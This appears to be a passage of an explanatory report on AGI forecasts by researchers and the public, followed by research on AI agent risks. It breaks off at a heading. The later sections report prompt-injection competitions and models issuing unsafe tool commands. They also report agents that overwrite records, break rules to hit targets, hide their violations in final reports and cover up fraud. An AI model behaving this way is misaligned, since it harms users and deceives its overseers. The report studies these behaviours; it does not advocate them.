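The song is harder to judge because it has to pass for a new song by a particular artist, so fooling a casual listener isn't enough. A fair test would play the artist's fans a mix of real and generated songs they had never heard, and see whether they could tell them apart better than chance.

Two milestones reached early would suggest that the researchers were somewhat too cautious about software, but would not show that they are too cautious in general. Grace and colleagues compared the forecasts for 18 of the tasks with those from 2016. The newer date was later for 15 of them, even though the researchers had brought forward the date for machines that can do everything. This may be partly because the team kept every old task on the list, including any it thought AI could already do, and respondents may give strange answers when asked to date something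 that has already happened.

### Whether current methods are enough

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 asked 103 researchers whether AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. According to Playtech, 52.4% said that it would, 19.4% said that current methods are sufficient, and 26.2% said that they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought a breakthrough was needed for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human experts in many fields.

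With 103 respondents, the margin of error is nearly ten percentage points each way even if the sample was random, so the 52.4% who said AGI requires a breakthrough may not reflect a majority of the field. Some of them also thought AGI was near or already here. Of all respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 66% and 52.4% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents must have said both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it exists or will arrive within five years. For this group, doubts about current methods did not mean a late forecast, though people sometimes cite such doubts as if they did.

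In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, training data, funding or better algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, but they gave all five a substantial role. Many answered 0% or 100%, and the team suspects that some of them misunderstood the question. Still, the answers suggest that few researchers attributed the decade's progress to cheaper computing alone, so most had little reason to expect that more computing would be enough by itself.

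### Can AI researchers forecast AI?

People who can publish machine learning research may not be able to put good probabilities on events decades away. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents know the technology but may lack forecasting skill, or knowledge of the politics and economics that also affect the date. The median respondent had worked in their area for only five years.

Much of the evidence that these forecasts are unreliable comes from the survey itself. Changing only the question format could double the predicted number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and asking about jobs instead moved the date by 69 years. Respondents also disagreed with each other, and 56% thought their own view of when HLMI would arrive differed at least moderately from the typical researcher's. AI Impacts accepts that with answers this far apart, the average respondent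 must be fairly inaccurate, but adds that the combined forecast could still be good because individual errors may cancel out. However, averaging would not remove an error that most researchers share, such as overreacting to the last year's news.

One of AI Impacts' two replies to the objection is that every decision about AI already depends on a guess about the future, and a guess from thousands of informed people is often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. This is a good argument for using some forecast, but a weaker one for using this survey's, because researchers are not the only informed people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for example, puts the same questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

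The more convincing reply is that surveys can show what researchers believe even if those researchers forecast badly. They can therefore refute the claim, which people used to make, that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe. In the 2024 round, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, as Portfolio reports, up from 5% a year earlier. The surveys are also good evidence that researchers expect human-level AI much sooner than they did in 2022, but much weaker evidence that it will arrive around 2042. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates, and thinks they are often a better reason to study a question urgently than to act on the exact figure.

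## What the public expected from 2021 to mid-2026

In a 2023 survey, Americans' median guess was that AGI was two years away. In another team's 2024 survey, 72% of Swedes said AI would not lead to machines that can do every job as well as people. Both teams surveyed ordinary adults with some care, but they asked very different questions. When people have never had to think about a date, their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

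### Guesses in years

The two-year figure comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, runs it mainly to learn what people think about AI systems that might have feelings. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) reports three waves, each with a sample matching the US adult population on age, gender, ethnicity, income and education. The first had 1,232 respondents in late 2021, and the second had 1,169 in April and May 2023. The third had 1,099 between May and July 2023 and added questions about advanced AI.

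Those questions began "If you had to guess, how many years from now do you think that" and then named an event. People could give a number, say the event had already happened or say it never would, but they could not say they didn't know. Excluding everyone who answered "never", the median was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

The survey didn't define AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence for respondents. The Sentience Institute reasonably wanted a baseline of what the public takes the words to mean, but this makes the answers nearly impossible to compare with anyone else's. Researchers usually treat AGI as roughly human-level AI. The public expected AGI three years before human-level AI, so many respondents must have taken "general" to mean something weaker. Someone who had used ChatGPT to write a wedding speech and fix a spreadsheet could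 fairly call it general. The identical dates for human-level AI and superintelligence suggest that people either saw little difference between the two or gave a round number for both.

Another pair of AIMS questions, answered by the same people, shows how much the format matters. The second wave asked how many years it would take for AI to become sentient, which the survey defined as able to have good and bad experiences. Only 10% said "never", and the median was five years. The survey also asked whether AI could ever be sentient, this time with "not sure" as an option. 24% said it never could, and 38% were not sure. So at least 14% of respondents said AI could never be sentient, yet gave a date for it or said it had already happened.

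Asking people "how many years" it will be until something happens assumes that it will happen, and many people accept that assumption. Anthis and colleagues found that the expected date for sentient AI had come closer since 2021, but they advise caution because they had changed the question's wording since then.

### Choosing a decade

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports an online poll of 2,003 British adults, run from 8 to 14 March 2023 by Public First, a British research and polling company. Respondents chose a period instead of typing a number. The median answer for when an AI would be as smart as a human was 2030 to 2039, and 21% said that one already existed.

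Americans expected it sooner. In Public First's US edition of the same year, the average expectation was between 2023 and 2029, and 28% said it had already happened. The follow-up, Dupont, Ali and colleagues' *What does the public think about AI?* (2024), asked Americans when someone was likely to develop an AI, "either a computer program or a robot", that is as smart as a human. 55% said by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% the year before, and 28% again thought it had already happened.

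In the American results for 2023, the average answer fell before 2030, even though only 56% expected human-level AI by the end of 2039. The likeliest explanation is that Public First worked out the average from people who named a period and left out those who said "never" or "don't know". Suppose that 70 people in 100 named a period. The middle answer is then about the 35th, and 28 people had said that such an AI already exists, so only seven more need to choose the years up to 2029. The same answers can therefore support a headline about the 2020s or one about the 2030s, depending on whether people who named no period are counted.

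The American public's expected dates did not move between 2023 and 2024, even though more people said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. In 2024, 51% said so, up by about a fifth on the year before. AI researchers brought their dates forward in the same period. The public's dates may therefore have little to do with how people think the technology is going. They were already early in the Center for the Governance of AI's 2018 survey.

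Public First also asked what an AI would have to do to count as being as smart as a human. Respondents could tick several answers, and the British ones chose:

| What the AI would have to do | Share of British adults |
|---|---|
| Feel emotions | 49% |
| Hold a conversation with a human | 46% |
| Be creative | 44% |
| Discover a new scientific idea | 37% |
| An AI could never be as smart as a human | 13% |

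Someone who requires only that an AI can hold a conversation could look at ChatGPT in March 2023 and answer "already", while someone who requires it to have emotions is waiting for something that no AI benchmark measures. Although both answered the same question, an average of their dates describes neither event. More than 40% of Americans also required emotions in 2024, so this view was not limited to Britain.

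In 2024 Dupont and colleagues added a question about an AI at least ten times as intelligent as a human. About half of Americans expected one by the end of the 2040s. Fewer people said that one already existed than said so of human-level AI, and somewhat more said that it never would. At least in the aggregate, people expected the more advanced AI to arrive later, whereas the AIMS respondents had given the same five years for human-level AI and superintelligence.

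### A yes-or-no question in Sweden

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, had the best sample of these polls. They invited 4,046 adults chosen at random from the Swedish population, first online and then with a paper questionnaire for those who hadn't replied. Between 24 June and 21 October 2024, 1,026 people (25%) completed the survey. The respondents had not signed up for a polling panel, but people interested in AI may still have been more likely to reply.

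Respondents first said whether they thought AI development will or will not produce machines able to do every type of job as well as people. Only those who chose "will" went on to a second question, which offered six periods for when this would happen. Neither question had a "don't know" option. Respondents later answered a pair of questions in the same format about superintelligent machines that humans cannot control.

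Adding up the periods gives the share of Swedes who expected each development by a given time:

| Time from the 2024 survey | Machines that do all jobs as well as humans | Superintelligence that humans cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Within 10 years | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| Within 15 years | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| Within 20 years | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| Ever | 28.4% | 33.9% |

Swedes surveyed by Fors Connolly and colleagues were mostly sceptical that machines would ever do every job, but those who expected it thought it would come fairly soon. 28.4% of respondents expected it, and only 5.4% of respondents chose "more than 20 years". Among those who expected it, the most common answer was 6 to 10 years and the median was 11 to 15. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which says that Swedes project AGI beyond 20 years.

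Some of the 72% who chose "will not" may still have thought such machines were possible. Someone who sees a 40% chance of them would have to choose "will not" as the likelier answer. The yes-or-no format therefore hides much of the respondents' uncertainty, especially the chance they give to the less popular answer. The results for this question also exclude 88 of the 1,026 respondents, who either skipped it or said "will" without choosing a period. Some of them were probably unsure.

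The wording also set a very high bar, and Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that the wording made their respondents more sceptical. They note that it resembles AI Impacts' question about full automation of labour, for which researchers also gave very late dates.

Among the Swedes who expected such machines, the date they chose did not correlate significantly with education, gender, age or self-rated knowledge of AI. That group had fewer than 300 people, so a weak correlation could easily have gone undetected. For uncontrollable superintelligence, people who rated their own knowledge higher tended to choose slightly later dates, and older people tended to choose slightly earlier ones.

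### The same hundred people, asked both ways

An invented example shows how honest answers can produce both a median of two years and a belief of 28%. Suppose 100 people answer an AIMS-style question that doesn't define AGI, and then a Swedish-style question about machines that can do all jobs.

| People | What they think | Years until AGI | Will machines do all jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ChatGPT is already general, but no machine will ever do every job | Already | No |
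| 24 | Much the same, but AI needs two more years | 2 | No |
| 13 | They have no idea | 5 | No |
| 28 | Machines will do every job in 15 years | 15 | Yes |
| 10 | AI will never be general or do every job | Never | No |

The median for the first question excludes the ten people who said "never" and counts "already" as zero years. Of the remaining 90 answers, the 45th and 46th are both two, so the median is two years. For the second question, 28 people said yes, and nobody lied or changed their mind between the questions.

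The counting rules alone can move the first result:

| Question and counting rule | Median |
|---|---|
| AGI, leaving out "never" | 2 years |
| AGI, counting "never" as later than any date | 5 years |
| AGI, leaving out both "never" and "already" | 5 years |
| Machines that do all jobs, asked in years, leaving out "never" | 15 years |

In the last row, the 49 people who think that AI is general or nearly so would say "never", because they don't believe a machine will do every job. The 13 who have no idea still say five years, and the 28 believers still say 15. The median of these 41 remaining answers is 15 years. Fixing the definition moved the median by 13 years, far more than either change to the counting did. The main result is that 59 people now say "never", but the median hides this because it excludes them.

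If the poll had a "don't know" option, the 13 guessers would choose it on both questions. The AGI median would stay at two years. The share expecting machines to do all jobs would stay at 28% if the pollster counted the "don't know" answers in the total, and would rise to 32% (28 out of 87) if the pollster left them out.

These numbers are made up, and real answers are surely messier. But the example relies only on what the polls show: people understand the same word differently, they give dates for events they don't expect if the question assumes those events will happen, and pollsters exclude different answers from their results. A newspaper that reports "Americans expect AGI in two years" should at least say how the poll counted people who answered "never".

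### Why more Swedes expected superintelligence

More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (33.9%) than expected machines that can do every job as well as people (28.4%). This seems backwards, since a superintelligence ought to be harder to build. About 940 people answered each question, so sampling error probably doesn't explain a gap of more than five percentage points.

More Swedes expected machines to do all jobs within 10 years than expected uncontrollable superintelligence in that time, and the same was true for 15 years. At 20 years the two shares were practically equal. The total for superintelligence was higher only because 10.8% of Swedes put it more than 20 years away, twice as many as chose that period for machines doing all jobs. So more Swedes thought superintelligence might come eventually, but they did not expect it to come first.

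Someone can hold both views without contradicting themselves. "All types of jobs" includes hairdressers, midwives and priests, and a machine in a data centre could outthink everyone and escape human control without being able to cut hair. The two views are harder to reconcile over several decades, though, because such a machine could presumably help to build capable robots.

It also matters that the superintelligence question asked about a danger. Fors Connolly and colleagues grouped respondents who gave similar answers. Members of the largest group (47% of respondents) were mostly hopeful and had an 11% chance of expecting uncontrollable superintelligence. Members of the second group (42%) had a 65% chance of expecting it, and were about as likely to expect mass unemployment (70%) and serious damage to democracy (69%). People seem to have answered the superintelligence question largely according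 to how worried they were about AI in general. The question about jobs sounds more neutral, so it gave them less opportunity to express that worry.

But the wording also meant that people who expected superintelligence to stay under human control had to answer "will not". The share of Swedes who expected superintelligence of any kind may therefore have been higher than 33.9%, which would make the oddity bigger.

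### YouGov's question about machines surpassing people

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that most polls about AI are one-offs and that comparable data over several years is rare. The polling company YouGov is one of the few to repeat its questions. In March 2025, it asked 1,132 adult US citizens how likely it is that AI will "eventually become more intelligent than people". It asked another 1,099 from 31 March to 2 April 2026, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) gives their answers.

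| Answer | March 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It already is | 13% | 10% |
| Very likely | 25% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 22% | 24% |
| Not very likely | 15% | 13% |
| Not likely at all | 9% | 14% |
| Not sure | 17% | 19% |

The share who thought that AI had surpassed people or was likely to do so fell from 60% to 54%. With samples this small, a fall of six points is barely more than chance would produce. The combined share who gave the two most confident answers fell from 38% to 30%, which is less likely to be due to chance. In that year, AI became more capable, and the share of Americans who used AI tools at least weekly rose from 28% to 37%. Using AI more didn't convince people that it would surpass them, and may have made them more doubtful.

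Over the same year, the share who were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race rose from 37% to 45%. So Americans became less sure that AI would ever outsmart people and more worried that it would wipe them out. As in Sweden, fear of AI and belief in its abilities are separate things, and a poll about one is a poor guide to the other. (An AI need not be smarter than people to be dangerous, of course, so the two answers don't strictly conflict.)

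The word "eventually" means that YouGov's question cannot give a date. But in the 2026 poll, YouGov also asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 kinds of work, both now and ten years from now. Each respondent saw a random 15 of them. Adding together "much better", "somewhat better" and "about equal" gives the share who thought that AI at least matched the professionals:

| Kind of work | Now | In ten years |
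|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 25% |

These people expected little to change by 2036. Of the 22 kinds of work, driving had the largest gain, at 12 points, and most of the others changed by less than the sampling error. A majority expected AI to match professionals in only five: translation, software, weather forecasting, personal recommendations and predicting the stock market.

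Only 25% of Americans thought AI would match people at complex ethical decisions by 2036, so no more than about a quarter can have expected it to match them at all 22 or to bring anything like full automation. This is much more consistent with the 13% of Swedes who expected machines to do every job within ten years than with the AIMS median of two years for AGI. Lay people, much like AI researchers, become sceptical when they think about particular jobs.

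A third YouGov poll shows how easily the share who say AI already surpasses people can change. In April 2026, only 10% of Americans chose the answer that AI is already more intelligent than people. From 16 to 20 July, YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person, and 33% said better, 25% said about the same, and 29% said worse.

A sudden change of heart within four months is possible but unlikely. The July question asked people to compare AI with the average person, whereas "people" in the April question could include the cleverest. It also asked directly about the present, while the April question asked about the future and offered "it already is" as one answer among six. Even the type of thinking made a difference in July:

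| Compared with humans, AI is | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| At questions that need factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| At questions that need complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| At questions that need creativity | 25% | 37% |

The share of Americans who think that human-level AI has arrived is therefore 10%, 28% or 33%, depending on the poll. None of these figures is wrong, but polls can show whether the share has risen or fallen only if the pollster kept the wording the same.

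### Whether an earlier date changes minds

People who campaign for AI regulation often stress how soon advanced AI might come, presumably because they think a closer date makes people more willing to act. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults. They told respondents that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, would come in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and compared the groups' answers. The date slightly affected how worried people were, but barely affected what they expected from AI or which policies they supported.

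The earliest and latest dates were 34 years apart, so the weak effect is informative. One possible explanation is that many respondents already had a view and kept it. In Public First's American poll from about the same time, 28% thought that human-level AI already existed, and a date of 2026 is unlikely to have alarmed them. Another is that opinions on policy never depended much on the date, since people who want the government to be careful with a technology may want that however far off it is. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 63% of Americans supported a ban on AGI that is smarter than humans, and 71% supported regulation to slow AI development.

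Those policy answers need a little caution too, because some people agree with whatever statement they see. In AIMS, 71% agreed with a statement supporting the regulation and 37% agreed with one opposing it, a total of more than 100%. This is a much smaller problem than the one with the dates, since a clear majority favours the regulation with either wording.

The experiment cannot show how people respond to events they live through. Respondents can easily doubt, forget or ignore a year given in a questionnaire. Someone whose employer replaces half the office with software learns about AI from experience, and hears about it again from colleagues and the news. An event also gives people something specific to be angry about, which a date such as 2030 does not. Menon and Zhang's result is therefore good evidence that publicising a forecast won't change many minds by itself, but it provides very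 little evidence about the effect of a serious accident.

### What Americans thought of agents in 2024

Public First's 2024 poll of Americans, which Dupont and colleagues published that May, is a useful record of opinion before AI agents became widely available and before the incidents of 2026. Dupont and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on agents in 2024.

Americans were more cautious about these uses of AI than about simpler ones, such as research or early warning of a medical condition. Younger people were more interested, and a majority of those under 35 would at least try an AI personal tutor, personal assistant, workout coach or financial adviser. Only 20% of all Americans were interested in an AI companion such as a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend, compared with well over 40% of men under 35.

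Most of these roles hardly need an agent. A chat assistant can do the whole job of a tutor or workout coach through conversation. A personal assistant that sends emails or a financial adviser that moves money does need to be an agent, but we can't tell from people's interest in trying such a product how many would have let it act without asking first.

Most respondents also had little experience with AI. Only 13% regularly used a chatbot based on a language model, and 32% were confident they could explain how modern AI models work. They tended to think AI was strongest at maths and weakest at sounding sympathetic. Dupont and colleagues considered this almost the opposite of the truth about language models at the time. Someone who thinks of AI as a very good calculator would expect an agent to be cold but reliable, and might be more willing to let it manage a bank account than write a condolence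 letter.

Americans in this poll worried most about misinformation, which a chat assistant can produce without taking any action itself. But when Public First asked them to suppose that someone built a superintelligence within thirty years, 47% thought it would be likely to seek power for itself, and 40% thought it would try to destroy human civilisation.

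## How the risks changed as chat assistants became agents, 2023 to 2025

Researchers described the dangers of AI agents before companies were selling many agents. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) named four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination, rather than drawing a line between agents and other systems. They argued that people should work out the likely harms before such systems spread.

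### The four characteristics

Suppose the owner of a small firm wants customers to pay their overdue invoices. A chat assistant and an agent could both help, but they differ on all four characteristics:

| Characteristic | Definition | Chat assistant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it | The owner says which customer to write to and what the letter should cover | The owner asks it to get the invoices paid, and it works out the rest |
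| Directness of impact | How far its actions affect the world with no person in between | The owner reads the letter and sends it | It sends letters from the owner's account |
| Goal-directedness | How far it behaves as if built to achieve a measurable objective | It writes a letter, whether or not anyone then pays | It keeps working to bring the unpaid total down |
| Long-term planning | How far its decisions depend on one another over time, or on long-range predictions | Each letter is a separate request | It sends a reminder, waits two weeks and chooses the next step by who has paid |

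One characteristic alone is not enough for agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they do one specified job in one place. Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but don't count them as having agency.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, also treats agency as a matter of degree, but its measure includes how reliably a system achieves its goals. An agent that often fails therefore counts as less agentic, though it isn't necessarily safer, since an unreliable agent with access to a bank account can do more damage than a reliable one.

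### Who is responsible

Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Four parties could have done more to prevent this, so each can blame another. The model's developer could have made it more reliable. The deployer, which built the product around the model, could have required approval for purchases. The user could have kept the payment card away from a system known to make mistakes, and the airline could have insisted that a human confirm the booking.

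This problem is smaller with a chat assistant, because a person buys the ticket. An agent may buy it when the last human decision was a vague request made an hour earlier. In Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, Gillian Hadfield, an AI governance expert at Johns Hopkins University, raises the related question of whether the organisation or the algorithm is accountable if an agent signs a contract for an organisation and later breaks its terms.

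Chan and colleagues argue that calling a system an agent does not make people less responsible for it. They give the example of an employer, whom a court can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They propose that society agree on what developers, deployers and users should each do, so that after an accident people can ask who fell short. How responsibility is divided may depend on the setting. For a diagnostic agent, more may fall on the doctor if a hospital uses it, and more on the company if it sells the agent to consumers as an app.

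In the cheesecake case, it seems best to start with the deployer, because adding one approval button would protect all its users. Otherwise, each user would have to find out separately how far to trust the agent.

### Mistakes that become actions

A chat assistant's mistake has no effect until someone acts on it, but an agent's mistake can itself be an action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything in the outside world. The agent renamed an account, which can be reversed, and sent a message to the wrong person, which can't.

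The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a run can do. Supervision could also take little effort, since a person who approved only the two outside actions would have had 96 fewer decisions to make. They would still have had to notice the wrong name on an otherwise sensible message. Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many decisions make each one quickly and with less thought, which is a good reason to save approvals for actions that are hard to undo.

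The damage also depends on what the agent can reach. An invoicing agent that can only read the firm's bank statements might report a wrong balance, but one that can make payments might send money to the wrong supplier. An agent with access to an email inbox may also be able to get into other accounts, because the inbox receives their password-reset links. Users have a reason to grant more access than a job needs, because setting narrow permissions takes effort and an agent that lacks a permission it needs stops halfway.

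### How small error rates add up

An agent may need to take a long series of correct actions, so even rare errors can make failure likely. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and success at one step doesn't affect the next, then

P(all *n* steps succeed) = *p*ⁿ.

| Success rate per step | All 10 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed | All 500 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
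| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

An agent can move from the first row to the second by checking its own work. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of those errors, an error remains in 0.1% of steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same relationship to find the longest task, *H* steps, that a model can complete with success rate *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

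A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it can complete a task ten times as long, 693 steps, with the same success rate. This helps explain how time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete, can grow quickly while scores on short tests barely change.

A 90% success rate is still low for an agent that works every day. An agent that does one 100-step job a day with 99.9% accuracy per step has a 95% chance of making at least one unrepaired error within 30 days.

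The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task and that the agent never corrects itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* acknowledges that real models depart from both assumptions. Errors may also cluster in some runs. Suppose that half of an agent's runs have no errors and the other half have an error in 2% of steps. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but 57% of 100-step runs now succeed, instead of 37%. The failures are worse, though, because the error-prone runs contain two errors each on average.

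Agents can be better at repairing mistakes than people expect. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents ran hundreds of experiments across two research projects and overcame every technical obstacle except one software bug. Nine of the 11 people surveyed had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Human experts still found faults in the finished work, such as a small and poorly justified training dataset. The nine-in-ten repair rate is more plausible for crashes than for badly chosen datasets, because a crash produces an error message. An agent also can't take back a message it has already sent.

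### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them as if its user had given them. An agent that handles invoices has to read documents written by strangers. Its language model receives both the user's request and these documents as text, and it can mistake instructions in a document for the user's.

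In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition to attack agents, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour tested. The competition counted both attacks typed directly into the chat and attacks hidden in outside material:

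| What the attacker wanted | Success when typed into the chat | Success when hidden in outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All attacks | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These percentages are higher than the 3.4% of attempts that succeeded because they are shares of user sessions, each of which could presumably include several attempts. Prohibited actions were the hardest thing to obtain by asking but the easiest to obtain through outside material. Participants chose which attacks to try, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but a gap that large is hard to explain by their choices alone.

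A later competition required more of the attackers. In most of its 41 scenarios, they had to make the agent take the harmful action and also hide it from the user in its final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rules and the way of counting had changed since the first competition, so these results don't prove that agents had become safer.

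Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks of this type and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote an attack, which real attackers can rarely do. But a real attacker can put one text in front of many agents. If 1,000 agents read a page and each had a 0.5% chance of obeying its instructions, about five would obey on average. The actual number could easily be zero or several hundred, because a text that works once on a model may well work on it again.

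Neither competition found that more capable models were reliably harder to attack, so companies can't count on the next model to solve the problem.

### Harmful requests in chat and with tools

AI companies train chat assistants to refuse harmful requests. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same models also refuse when they can act. It used 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, with each request presented as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools and extra pressure to comply. The tools included one for placing trades and another for changing a student's grade. A program checked whether the model had tried to use a tool in a forbidden way, for example by skipping a required authorisation.

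The five models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When given tools and put under no extra pressure, they issued unsafe tool commands for 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused. Qwen3-14B, which had the highest rate, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, then issued unsafe commands for about 150 of those 289.

Command R had the lowest rate, partly because it often didn't use tools even when the request was harmless. It used a tool for less than half of harmless requests and only 11% of harmful ones, and every use on a harmful request was unsafe.

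The experiment has three important limits. When the models had tools, the prompts mentioned them, so the wording changed along with the models' abilities, and Gupta and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two effects. The software never carried out the commands. All five models are fairly small or old ones that anyone can download, so the numbers may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

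But other studies suggest that the effect is real. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in refusal appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. The models still identified the request as harmful. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models and found that each sometimes refused in words while carrying out the forbidden action with a tool. This happened 219 times even when the instructions stressed safety.

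The software around a model also affects its safety. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) put the same models into five agent programs for scientific work. An automated attack got GPT-5.5 to comply with 2% of harmful requests when the model ran by itself, and with 38% to 60% when it ran inside the agent programs. In one of the programs, however, the models complied with plain harmful requests no more often than they did by themselves, or slightly less often. Developers can therefore build an agent without making its model less safe, at least against simple requests.

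Whether agents become more or less safe during a long session probably depends on when the harmful request comes. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found more failures to refuse as the number of tool uses grew. The request came at the start, so the results of the agent's work piled up after it, and repeating the request made every tested model more likely to refuse. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that seven models were least safe at the start of a session and became safer after some routine tasks. In that study, the harmful request came after the routine tasks, so it was still recent when the model responded.

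A separate safety check can make agents much more likely to refuse harmful tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused no harmful tasks when they worked as agents without such a check. With an explicit check and the option to refuse, both refused more than 90% of harmful tasks and still completed at least 93% of harmless ones.

### Goals that override limits

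An agent can also do harm when nobody has asked it to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a performance target that they could meet only by cheating. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients for a medical trial but found only 30. Another 25 had a test result just above the limit. With no evidence, one model decided that those results "might be data entry errors" and overwrote all 25 records so that the patients qualified.

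In the updated version of the study, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Nine of the 12 models broke limits in at least a quarter of their runs. Several did so about as often when the instructions only mentioned the target as when the instructions required them to meet it. Some models later judged their own conduct unethical, which suggests that they had the knowledge to behave better.

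Li and colleagues built the loopholes on purpose and used other AI models as judges. They say the benchmark cannot estimate how often such violations happen in real workplaces. It has so few scenarios that even the perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of almost 9%.

Those agents received their limits in their instructions, but an employee finds many limits elsewhere, such as in a handbook or on a screen that shows a missing signature. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in seven imaginary organisations with staff directories, documents and chat messages. In each of 97 scenarios, a user hands over a task and leaves, and the agent can finish it only by breaking a rule that appears either in an internal document or in the user's request. The team also tested persistence. In half of these runs, the software prompted the agent to keep going until it had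 finished, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

The averages for 12 models that anyone can download were:

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Where the rule appeared mattered more than persistence did. With persistence, 98.3% of the document-rule violations happened after the rule had appeared on screen, so the agents hadn't overlooked the rules. In 87 of 98 such violations sampled, the agent had written the rule in its own notes before it acted. The agents seem to treat a user's request as an order and a company document as background information. Users could copy the important rules into their requests, but nobody can list every rule of an organisation, and users often don't know them all.

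The averages combine two very different groups of models. Without persistence, six models broke rules in documents 50% to 66% of the time, while the other six did so no more than 6.2% of the time. GLM 5.3, the best of them, broke them only 1% of the time even with persistence. So giving a model a goal doesn't inevitably cause the problem.

The scenarios are also harsher than ordinary work. Lee and colleagues made the rule and the goal conflict every time and left the agent nobody to ask, so the only way to obey was to stop. Most real tasks have no such conflict, and a sensible employer would let the agent ask a question. The final reports are more worrying because the agents often did not disclose that they had broken a rule, so an employer who read only the report would think the job had gone well.

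In a much-discussed 2025 experiment, Anthropic placed agents in a simulated company and concluded that language models could become "insider threats". *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes this as a test of whether an agent would threaten or harm people who were defending the company's legitimate interests. It then sets the company's interests against the law, and reports that agents covered up fraud and violent crime. Together, the two experiments show that loyalty to an employer is not a good enough aim for an agent. It is less clear what an agent should do instead. The same paper notes that another 2025 study tested whether agents would secretly report a company's crimes to the authorities, but did not specify whether they should.

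### Many agents at once

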